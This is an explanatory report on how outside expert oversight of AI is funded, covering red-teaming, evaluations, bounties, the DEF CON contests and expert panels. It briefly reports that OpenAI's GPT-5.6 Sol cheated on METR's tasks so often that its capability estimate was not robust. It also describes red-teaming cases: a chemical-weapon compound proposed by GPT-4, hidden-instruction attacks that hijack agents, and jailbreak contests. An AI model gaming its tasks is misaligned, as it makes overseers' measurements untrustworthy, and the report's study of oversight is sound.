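# Unpaid expert labour in AI oversight and what it does to scrutiny

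## What counts as unpaid expert work in AI oversight?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking AI systems, and the companies that build them, for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of this checking themselves. Some is done by outsiders, including university researchers, nonprofit testing organisations, government institutes, doctors and biologists with specialist knowledge, and ordinary users who come across a fault. Many of these outsiders don't charge the developer, so they are unpaid in one sense. But "unpaid" in this sense covers both a volunteer who gives up weekends to test a chatbot and a salaried scientist at a charity with millions of dollars in donations.

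### The kinds of outside work

Evaluation before release means testing a model that the public cannot use yet, which takes expert judgement as well as computer time. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, ran one such test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that the model could finish half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

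Red-teaming means probing a system as an adversary would, to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers with backgrounds in 29 countries, according to its account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

In a methodology review, outside experts check a developer's tests and reasoning rather than running tests themselves. OpenAI asked for one in 2025 for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Its staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so the reviewers studied the methods and results over several weeks and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted.

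Structured probing by subject experts resembles red-teaming, but it aims to judge what a model can do, whereas red-teamers try to break particular safeguards. OpenAI, for example, gave a panel of specialists a version of its model that refuses no request and asked them to try biological scenarios of their own. The specialists then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

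Flaw reports come after an AI system's release, and anyone can make one. Longpre (2025) observed in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that people who find a flaw tend to keep quiet, email a single company or post about it on social media.

Advisory panels supply opinions rather than test results. OpenAI's Global Physician Network and Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, for example, advise it on mental health and user well-being. Experts who draft standards work even further from any particular model, because they write general rules for how to test. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has outlined a first draft of a standard on AI testing. The draft will feed into the work of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, where NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor.

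Not all unpaid expert work in AI oversight is scrutiny. *Third-Party Assessments for Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates work that checks a developer's safety claims from work that adds expertise or staff to the developer's own testing team. An unpaid biologist who fills a gap in that team donates labour to the company, but it is less clear whether the biologist also oversees the company.

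### Six ways of paying for it

Somebody bears the cost of every hour of this work. The table sorts the arrangements by who that is.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost of the expert's time | Unpaid by the developer? | Unpaid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay | The expert | Yes | Yes |
| Employer-funded time | A university, charity, firm or government | Yes, unless the employer is a developer | No |
| Donor or government grant | Donors or taxpayers | Yes, unless the donor is a developer | No |
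| Payment in kind | The expert or a funder, offset by free model use, early access or credit | In money, yes | Depends on who else pays |
| Contingent pay | The developer for findings that qualify, the expert for all other hours | For those who find nothing | For those who find nothing, unless someone else pays |
| Fee | The developer | No | No |

The two claims fully coincide only in the first row. A nurse who notices a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose and emails the developer in the evening gets nothing from anyone. Longpre noted in 2025 that there was no reward for reporting most AI flaws, while Google alone had paid $12 million the previous year to researchers who found faults in its software.

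Employer-funded time is easy to overlook because the worker draws a normal salary. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) is the Frontier Model Forum's response to NIST's outline of a standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The people who wrote it were presumably paid a salary, though not by NIST. NIST got their work for free, but it came from an organisation of the companies whose models such a standard would cover.

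METR is the clearest case of donor money. It runs on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. Its evaluators are paid, but not by developers. The donor's identity also matters. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes reasoning tests for AI models, has accepted donations from AI labs while maintaining that the money does not influence its testing. Such gifts are grants in form, but they come from developers.

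Payment in kind is harder to classify. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, but it accepts API credits (prepaid use of a company's models) from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind. METR also uses "significant free tokens". Credits save a testing group money, but the provider may be able to withdraw them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes charitable grants as under the evaluator's control and provider credits as only partly so. Access can also be a reward in itself. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply to study models that were otherwise closed to outsiders.

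Contingent pay depends on the rules for what qualifies. OpenAI runs a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report qualifying flaws, for safety problems in its products. One category covers hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent, and the attack must succeed at least half the time. If a researcher spends a month on an attack that works four times in ten, it doesn't qualify. If a university pays the researcher's salary, the researcher was still paid for that month, though not by OpenAI.

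OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, and some decline it. The company uses "compensation" to mean direct payment, subsidised model use or both, so an assessor who accepts may receive no cash. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results. Two assessors could therefore do the same job on the same model, one paid by OpenAI and the other funded by a donor, and readers of the published findings might not know which was which.

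### First, second and third parties

Pay is one measure of how close a tester is to a company. Another is whether the tester is a first, second or third party, though writers define these labels differently. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give the conventional definitions from auditing. A company that audits its own products performs a first-party audit. A second-party audit is done by the other party to a contract, as when a public agency checks the face-recognition software it is buying. A third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) instead counts another team in the same organisation as a second party.

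Usage is even looser in AI testing. Longpre treats the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and OpenAI's network of red-teamers as second parties, and reserves "third party" for users, journalists and researchers who test from outside. OpenAI calls all its outside assessors third parties, whether or not it pays them. In that broad sense, third-party evaluation is testing by people outside the company that built the model. This definition is easy to apply but is a poor guide to how independent the evaluators are.

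Raji and colleagues also describe a stricter category, external oversight, in which the reviewer has no employment or contract with the company. They note that a hired consultant is not external because the company pays them, though some people would call the consultant a third party. Unpaid experts can also fail to qualify as external. For example, METR takes no money from OpenAI but tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a contract with the company.

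### Permission and secrecy

That contract was a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep what one learns confidential. Outsiders sign NDAs because they have no other way to test an unreleased model, which runs on computers the developer controls and can be queried only through an account the developer opens for them. In an interview reported by The Decoder in early 2026, Brundage said that no one was forcing the companies to work with outside experts at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that most outside assessment relies on public information and publicly available products. When developers grant deeper access, they usually use custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

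In published excerpts from its agreements, OpenAI refers to the tester as "Supplier". Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement, and the tester must get written approval before publishing. In METR's case, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions as a result. But it told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), even within METR only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know which developer they are working with, and they discuss it by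 codename.

These obligations still apply if the tester declines a fee. Once a model is public, anyone with an account can test it without signing an NDA, though company policies may still discourage them. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues for a safe harbour for good-faith research.

### The effective hourly rate

Prizes and bounties are easy to misread, because the organiser announces the money and nobody announces the hours. The effective hourly rate puts the two together:

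**Effective hourly rate = total money paid out ÷ total hours worked by everyone, including those who received nothing**

Suppose a developer offers a single $10,000 prize for breaking a safeguard, and a hundred people each spend 20 hours on it. The average pay is $5 an hour ($10,000 ÷ 2,000 hours), but the winner earns $500 an hour and the other 99 earn nothing.

The rate falls as more people enter a contest, and with 200 entrants it would be $2.50. The contest looks attractive to the developer because 2,000 hours of attention at a consultant's rate of, say, $100 an hour would have cost $200,000.

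An entrant's expected pay depends on skill, so it can differ from this average. If all hundred entrants are equally good, each has a 1% chance of winning and can expect $100 for 20 hours, or $5 an hour. A more skilled entrant with a 10% chance can expect $1,000, or $50 an hour, and the other 99 then average slightly less than $5. The formula also leaves out payment in kind and any salary entrants earn in the meantime. A low rate therefore shows that the prize pays badly, but the entrants may not be poor.

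### Freer or weaker?

There are two opposing expectations about how scrutiny changes when the developer does not pay. One is that unpaid reviewers are freer, because they can ask awkward questions and publish unwelcome answers without risking a fee. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* fits this expectation. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows what a paid reviewer would have written about the same document, and METR still relied on Anthropic for the non-public material it used.

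The other expectation is that unpaid reviewers are weaker because they have little time and few resources. The gpt-oss review, in which outsiders commented on experiments they could not have run, is some evidence for this. Donor funding helps, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient. METR's founder, Barnes, acknowledged in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that fundraising has limited even METR's recruitment to some degree, given the salaries AI companies offer. Money from developers would ease the shortage, but it might also reduce effort by displacing the motives people had for working unpaid, an effect known as crowding out.

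Both expectations could be correct, since a reviewer might be free to say anything but have had too little time to find much worth saying. They are also difficult to test separately, because volunteers often lack special access as well as pay, and either could explain a shallow review. A fair test would compare reviewers who differ in pay but have similar access and hours. Such comparisons are hard to find in AI, but scholarly peer review and software bug bounties are older and better documented.

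## Who pays for outside testing of AI models?

In 2022 OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other professionals to test GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. *OpenAI’s red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article, draws on interviews with more than a dozen of them. The testers included teachers, lawyers, risk analysts and security researchers, and each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months. OpenAI paid most of the interviewees about $100 an hour, according to several of them.

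Some of the work needed a lot of expertise. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, used GPT-4 to propose a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. He then connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi and found that it made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi. OpenAI used the team's findings to retrain the model before release.

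By Murgia's figures, OpenAI would have spent roughly $50,000 to $200,000 if it paid all 50 testers $100 an hour for 10 to 40 hours of work each. The total could be lower if some testers worked for nothing, or higher if some charged more.

### Dollars or clout?

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, discuss the GPT-4 team and Anthropic's and Microsoft's use of outside experts. They write that companies compensate such people in "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights" rather than dollars.

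Murgia's account is better evidence about GPT-4 because it comes from people who did the work. Gillespie and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft Research, give no source for their claim about rewards, and they state that their essay does not rest on a particular empirical study or on internal information from Microsoft. But Murgia's interviews cover only about a quarter of the team, and only "most" of that quarter reported being paid, so they show that OpenAI paid many of its testers, but not that it paid all of them. The interviews also don't cover Anthropic or Microsoft, where Gillespie and colleagues may be right. Testers who earn $100 an hour can also value the contacts they make.

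The essay is more useful as a survey of who does red-teaming. Company employees do some of it. They have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse the work or discuss it publicly. Developers also buy red-teaming from specialist firms and from vendors who supply crowdworkers, often overseas. For one early project, Anthropic had several hundred untrained crowdworkers try to make a chatbot behave badly. Volunteers and ordinary users do the rest.

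Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teaming to content moderation, which involves removing violent or abusive posts from social media. Platforms relied on moderators for years before the public learned what the job did to their mental health. A red-teamer may have to imagine being a terrorist or a child abuser, write what that person would write, and then read the model's reply. An employer may at least offer counselling, whereas volunteers get only what an event's organisers choose to provide. Unpaid testers can therefore suffer psychological harm as well as give up their time, and an hourly rate does not account for that harm.

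### OpenAI after GPT-4

OpenAI (2023) made its recruitment more regular by inviting experts to apply to a Red Teaming Network. It promised to pay members for their time on red-teaming projects but did not name a rate. It told applicants that even five hours in a year would be valuable. Five hours would earn a member $500 at the rate Murgia reported. OpenAI chose whom to invite to each project, so members it never invited would earn nothing.

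OpenAI said in the same announcement that researchers could apply for credits to study its products, which is payment in kind. It also said anyone could contribute tests to Evals, its open collection of model tests, but mentioned no payment for that. An expert could therefore be paid for one test, subsidised for another and unpaid for a third.

The numbers had grown by 2025, when OpenAI reported that more than 400 external testers and experts had spent more than 5,000 hours on GPT-5. These figures come from the system card, the safety document that accompanies the model. They average about 12.5 hours per person, near the bottom of the range for GPT-4. One group of 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security compared answers from GPT-5 and an older model without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-5 as safer 65% of the time. Microsoft, which backs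 OpenAI and so had a stake in the product, also assigned more than 70 of its own security and safety experts to the model on paid time.

OpenAI offers compensation to all the organisations that test for it, though some decline. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers to describe their financial ties to outside testers. OpenAI's response helps to show which ones decline. It reported no financial ties with METR, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It listed three other testers, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, as free of governance ties but not as free of financial ties. The likeliest explanation is that OpenAI pays these three, though it did not say so outright.

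OpenAI also gives API credits to all its assessors as needed. It told the institute that neither side considers the credits a financial incentive, because assessors use them mainly for the evaluations. That is partly fair, since assessors can't use credits as income, but the savings can matter. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes UK AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A group without free credits would have to raise that money elsewhere or run a weaker test.

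Some outsiders get early access to models, which may itself be valuable to them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses of the model before its release. It is unclear how much of this feedback counts as oversight. A business that tries a new model early may report a safety problem, but it may mostly want to know whether the model is good at the work the business needs done.

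### What other developers disclose

Of the other large developers, Google DeepMind is the clearest about payment. It told the Future of Life Institute that it pays outside testers for their time and has measures to keep payment from depending on their conclusions. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that Google DeepMind also paid the testers of the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, whom it did not name.

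The 2026 index lists UK AISI as the outside tester of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and marks the financial relationship as "not specified". The British government pays the institute's staff, so a fee from Anthropic seems unlikely. The year before, Apollo Research had also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo usually charges for its work, so Anthropic may well have paid it, but the index does not show whether it did.

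Meta named eight organisations that worked on its Muse Spark model, including Scale AI, Irregular, SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte. The index again lists the financial terms as not specified, but several of the eight are commercial firms, so at least some were probably paid. Meta still disclosed more than it had for its earlier Llama 4, for which the 2025 edition found no mention of outside testing before release.

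xAI went the other way. It told the institute in 2025 that outsiders had tested Grok-4 before release, without naming them, and that the longest access had lasted more than five weeks. It did not answer the 2026 survey, and the institute found no details of outside testing in the system card for Grok 4.1. The Chinese developer Z.ai replied that it had commissioned no outside testing of its latest model before release. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the institute found no public mention of any.

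Both developers that described their financial terms pay at least some testers. The others may also pay testers without mentioning it. The survey's questions about outside testers cover only testing before release and concern organisations more than individuals, so the answers would not include a professor who spends an evening trying to break a chatbot that has already been released.

### What evaluators say about their income

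Readers can check what developers disclose against evaluators' own accounts. METR accepts free tokens but no money from AI companies. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments.

METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, which gathers donations for ambitious charitable projects. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), donors gave about $38 million, including about $17 million for METR, to Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND to develop and run tests for dangerous capabilities. METR also lists foundations, individuals and UK AISI among its donors, so some of its money comes from British taxpayers. It earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, to provide technical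 help in assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI systems.

Barnes once said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, within limits. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation by frontier AI company employees or at their direction. Even a well-funded group has to choose which work to take on. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5 because of limited capacity and a longer-running pilot that OpenAI and METR already had under way.

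Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that AI testing should model itself on larger, established industries. It names no rates. It refuses other grants and investments from organisations whose models it evaluates, so a developer's money should reach Apollo only as payment for work.

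Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists its clients. Google DeepMind hired it for model evaluations in 2025, and OpenAI hired it to develop FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing models. METR, another evaluator, paid it for help with a software engineering benchmark, presumably with money from METR's donors. Epoch may omit engagements worth less than $30,000, so small jobs of the kind that individual experts do could be missing.

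### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund two of the testers that OpenAI listed as having no financial ties to it. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, so the total is probably somewhat higher. The £360 million is not an annual budget, and the newspaper does not give the period it covers.

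The institute's staff, excluding senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, about $195,000. At $100 an hour, OpenAI would have spent at most slightly more than that on the entire GPT-4 red team. The New York Times reports that many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. These people are not volunteers by any normal definition, but they are in effect contributing the difference in pay themselves.

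Developer money can also reach a government institute in other ways. The UK government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft were backing the Alignment Project, through which UK AISI funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI still reported no financial ties with the institute, presumably because this support is for research rather than testing. A broader definition of financial ties might include it.

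CAISI, part of NIST, has much less money than the British institute. For fiscal year 2026, Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000", as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, to expand NIST's AI work through the centre, with no guaranteed minimum. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) put CAISI's starting figure at $11 million and reported a request to raise it to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. Congress was still working on that budget as of June 2026. Even spread over ten years, the British institute's £360 million would come to about $48 million a year, more than four times CAISI's current funding.

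### Two thousand volunteers in Las Vegas

The largest well-documented case of unpaid testing took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks. Winners could get a high-end Nvidia graphics card, a form of contingent pay, but nearly all contestants did not receive one.

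If each DEF CON contestant had one full session, they spent a total of about 1,870 hours on the models. That is close to the most the GPT-4 team could have worked, and at $100 an hour it would have cost about $187,000. But a GPT-4 tester with 40 hours could follow up a strange answer over several weeks, while a DEF CON contestant who attempted all 21 tasks had less than two and a half minutes for each.

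The contestants sent about 165,000 messages and made 2,702 submissions, about one for every 61 messages. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of the attempts to produce faulty mathematics, 61% for geographic misinformation and 45% for legal misinformation. Getting the chatbots to break their own rules was harder. These percentages do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because contestants were trying to cause errors and presumably submitted the attempts they thought had worked.

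People don't need expertise to get a chatbot to do a sum wrong, and the organisers did not want only experts. Gillespie and colleagues note that the crowd included professional red-teamers, security consultants and doctoral students, but also novices and children with no programming knowledge. A company's own team would probably lack some of these people, but their presence also means that we cannot count all 1,870 hours as expert labour.

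The developers did not pay the volunteers, but the event took a great deal of organising. SeedAI, Humane Intelligence and DEF CON's AI Village ran it. Scale AI built the testing platform, the developers supplied their models, and the White House and several technology companies gave support. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, and therapists were on call in case the models' output upset anyone. The organisers then had to analyse the results. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary of the final report, which came out the year after the event.

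Gillespie and colleagues conclude that volunteer testing takes significant effort to organise and has no obvious way to scale up. Organisers must negotiate access to the models and depend on the developers' goodwill to get anything fixed. CyberScoop similarly took the event as a sign that building a red-teaming industry for AI would not be easy.

The next year's exercise drew fewer than a quarter as many people, but it did pay for results. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They had to show that the model's documentation needed changing, for example because it failed to disclose a hazard. The developer had agreed to assess their reports, and a panel from OLMo's safety programme judged them and awarded cash bounties. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, called this second event less flashy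 and more procedural, because it focused on how to report flaws in a single model rather than on finding striking prompts for many models.

The table brings the main arrangements together. Several entries rest on a company's own word, and one on inference.

| Who does the work | Who pays | In what form | How we know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 red team, about 50 experts | OpenAI, at least for most of those interviewed | About $100 an hour | Testers' accounts to Murgia |
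| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | OpenAI | Pay for time on projects, at an unstated rate | OpenAI's call for applicants |
| Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, for OpenAI | Probably OpenAI | Probably fees, plus API credits | Inference from OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute |
| Google DeepMind's outside testers | Google DeepMind | Pay for time | Its answers to the Future of Life Institute |
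| Meta's outside testers | Unknown | Unknown | The Future of Life Institute lists the testers but not the terms |
| METR | Donors, with a small European AI Office contract | Staff salaries, plus free tokens from developers | METR's account of its funding |
| Apollo Research, in general | The client | Fees at market value | Apollo Research's stated policy |
| UK AISI | British taxpayers | Staff salaries | The New York Times |
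| CAISI | American taxpayers | Government budget | Gates and Szakal |
| DEF CON 2023, 2,244 people | Contestants gave their time; sponsors supported the event | A graphics card for winners | Business Wire and *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* |
| DEF CON 2024, 495 people | Contestants gave their time; successful ones got bounties | Cash for accepted reports | *To Err is AI* |

### What nobody outside can count

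The table cannot show what share of outside testing is unpaid, because that would require both the hours people worked and the money they received, and the two rarely appear together. For GPT-4, we have an hourly rate from some of the testers and a wide range for their hours. For GPT-5, OpenAI published the total hours, but its account of the red-teaming does not include what it paid. If it paid everyone $100 an hour, the work cost $500,000. If half of those hours were unpaid, the work cost $250,000, but the published total would be the same.

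The GPT-5 average of 12.5 hours per person could also hide an uneven split of the work. Everyone may have done about a day and a half, or 25 specialists may have worked 80 hours each while the other 375 people worked eight. If they were unpaid, those specialists would have given up far more than the rest.

A fee paid to a testing firm does not show how much the experts who do the work receive. When Google DeepMind pays such a firm, the firm may pass most of the money to the experts or recruit some of them for little or nothing, and neither the developer's disclosure nor the firm's pricing policy would reveal which. The value of API credits is also uncertain, because a developer can quote the retail price even when the model use costs it much less to provide.

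The hours that people spend outside any programme are the hardest to count. A security researcher may work on a flaw for a week, get no reply from the company and drop it. Many chatbots have a button for marking a bad answer, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that users cannot see how, or whether, this feedback reaches the designers. Even the developers are unlikely to know how long someone spent finding the problem.

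## Are the experts on AI panels and standards committees paid?

Most members of expert AI panels get no fee, although the staff who support them are usually paid. Panel members mostly read, discuss and draft, whereas outside testers examine models. Governments rely on these panels for advice on what AI can do and what rules should apply to it.

The main public bodies are all recent. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which surveys research on AI's abilities and risks and grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes an annual report for member states. An EU scientific panel advises the European AI Office on enforcing the AI Act for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A separate group of experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily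 follow to show that they comply with the Act.

| Body | Experts | Expected time | Money | Staff support | Conflict-of-interest rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Over 30 writers, 24 senior advisers, and nominees of over 30 countries and organisations | Writers: one to two weeks full-time in 2024. Nominees: at least two meetings per report | Writers: a fee in 2024, amount not stated. Nominees: no published terms | 14 named staff | No employees of commercial companies among the writers recruited in 2024 |
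| UN panel | 40 | Three-year term, hours not stated | No pay | UN staff | Disclosure of all conflicts to the UN, with updates |
| EU scientific panel | 60 | Two-year renewable term, hours not stated | Travel expenses, plus fees for some assigned tasks | European Commission staff | No job or contract with an AI provider; public declarations |
| Code of Practice chairs and vice-chairs | 13 | Weekly work for about eight months | No pay | Contractors | No financial interest that could affect independence |

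### The International AI Safety Report

Paid and unpaid experts work on the same text here. In early 2024, Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, sought writers for the first edition through its *Call for applications*. Each would draft one or more sections of up to ten pages and revise them after comments. Mila offered co-author credit and compensation, but did not state the amount.

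The British government gave Mila a £720,000 contract to recruit the experts for the latest edition, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International Resource* (2025). If Mila had split all of it equally among 30 writers, each would have received £24,000. The real figure is probably much lower, because Mila also had to pay for its own staff and recruitment.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the procedures for the first edition, covers the government nominees' meetings and their right to comment but not their pay. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* lists the nominees, including Canada's chief science adviser and, for Brazil, a professor at the University of São Paulo. Both have employers, who appear to be funding their time. Governments also expect the nominees to promote the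 findings at home, which is closer to diplomacy than to review.

Nominees can comment on the report but can't block it. Under the 2024 procedures, Bengio had the final say on the content, and a nominee who still disagreed could ask for a footnote or an appendix. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also went to reviewers at 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These reviewers presumably worked on company time, and the writers decided which of their comments to accept. About 70 other people reviewed parts of it informally and were thanked in the acknowledgements.

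### The UN panel

The UN is the most explicit about pay. Its *Open Call for Candidates* describes a seat on the panel as "a non-remunerated position". More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries still applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*, and about 1.5% of them got a seat. Prestige evidently attracts applicants even without pay, but these figures don't measure how many good candidates stayed away because they could not afford three years of unpaid work.

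The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) also requires candidates for the panel to commit to taking a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing. The 40 members, who have other jobs, first met on 3 March 2026, and their first annual report was due about four months later, at a conference in Geneva in early July.

The General Assembly asked for staff support for the panel "within existing resources", without creating a new budget. It also encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate, provided they do so publicly, and its resolution does not bar AI developers from donating. Donors can, for example, pay for travel by people from developing countries.

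The first donors to the UN's scientific panel on AI were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the panel for naming these donors without giving amounts or conditions. They also found no published declarations of individual members' interests, although members must disclose their interests to the UN. They complain that outsiders cannot check for capture, though they do not treat the missing information as evidence of it. They point out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Dignum served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

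### The EU scientific panel

The EU pays members of its scientific panel for some tasks but not for the panel's ordinary work. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members earn a fee when the Commission appoints them to a task requested by the AI Office, either as the rapporteur, who leads it, or as a contributor. Each task can have one rapporteur and two contributors, so the other 57 members earn nothing from it. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) still requires all members to attend meetings systematically, prepare for them and comment on documents.

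On 9 October 2026, for example, the panel held a special meeting about AI models escaping human control and AI systems that improve themselves. Under the rules, a member who attended without an assigned task could claim travel costs but no fee.

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a risk across the EU. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that an alert allows the Commission to demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request safety measures. Members can start work on an alert without being asked, though a majority of the panel must then approve it. But fees depend on a request from the AI Office, so members who start an alert themselves would apparently do the panel's most independent work unpaid, in their spare time. One advantage is that nobody can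 accuse them of raising an alarm to earn a fee.

The regulation provides for "adequate remuneration" but sets no rate. The European Commission (2009) set a rate of €385 a day for attending meetings of its other scientific committees, plus an additional sum for rapporteurs that depended on the workload. The AI panel does not pay members simply for attending. For an eight-hour day, €385 is about €48 an hour. Many GPT-4 testers earned roughly twice that from OpenAI, although prices had risen by then.

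The panel's conflict-of-interest rules are the strictest of the four. Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, and the Commission publishes their declarations. These cover the past five years and include unpaid posts and non-monetary research support as well as jobs and grants, so the Commission recognises that a person can have a stake in a company without receiving money from it.

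But the ban covers only a member's own job and contracts, so it appears to allow people whose employers deal with developers. One member is Charlotte Stix, whom Bengio and colleagues list under Apollo Research, which usually charges for its testing. Another is Miles Brundage, whose nonprofit AVERI accepts API credits from several AI companies. Neither fact shows bias, and it would be hard to find 60 people who understand frontier AI and have no connection to the companies building it. Readers can at least see such links in the public declarations, which they can't do for the UN panel.

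The membership list also shows that these bodies often draw on the same people. Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. At least ten of the EU panel's 60 members, including Bengio, Stix and Brundage, also appear in the AI Safety Report as writers, advisers or reviewers. Adding up the seats on each panel therefore overstates how many experts are available. Agreement between the panels is also less persuasive because some of the same people are involved in more than one.

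### The Code of Practice

Drafting the Code of Practice was probably the heaviest unpaid job of the four. The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest to participate in the drawing-up* (2024) ruled out pay for participants and for the chairs and vice-chairs. The chairs and vice-chairs, who were academics and other independent experts, had to write successive drafts using everyone else's comments, run meetings and hold workshops with developers. The Office warned them to expect weekly commitments and "intensive working periods" from September 2024 to April 2025, but the final Code did not come out until July 2025. It includes rules on when developers must use external evaluators.

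If each of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs gave one day a week for 30 weeks, paying them at the Commission's 2009 rate of €385 a day would have cost €11,550 each, or about €150,000 in total. This is a small sum for a document that some of the world's richest companies use to show they are obeying the law. The true number of days could be much higher.

Around 1,000 stakeholders also took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission. The AI Office paid none of them, but developers had an advantage. Their policy staff could read each draft and send detailed comments during office hours, while an academic without a grant for the work had to fit it around teaching. Developers also got their own workshops with the chairs in addition to the general meetings. The Office said this was because the Code was mainly addressed to them.

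### Panels that companies choose

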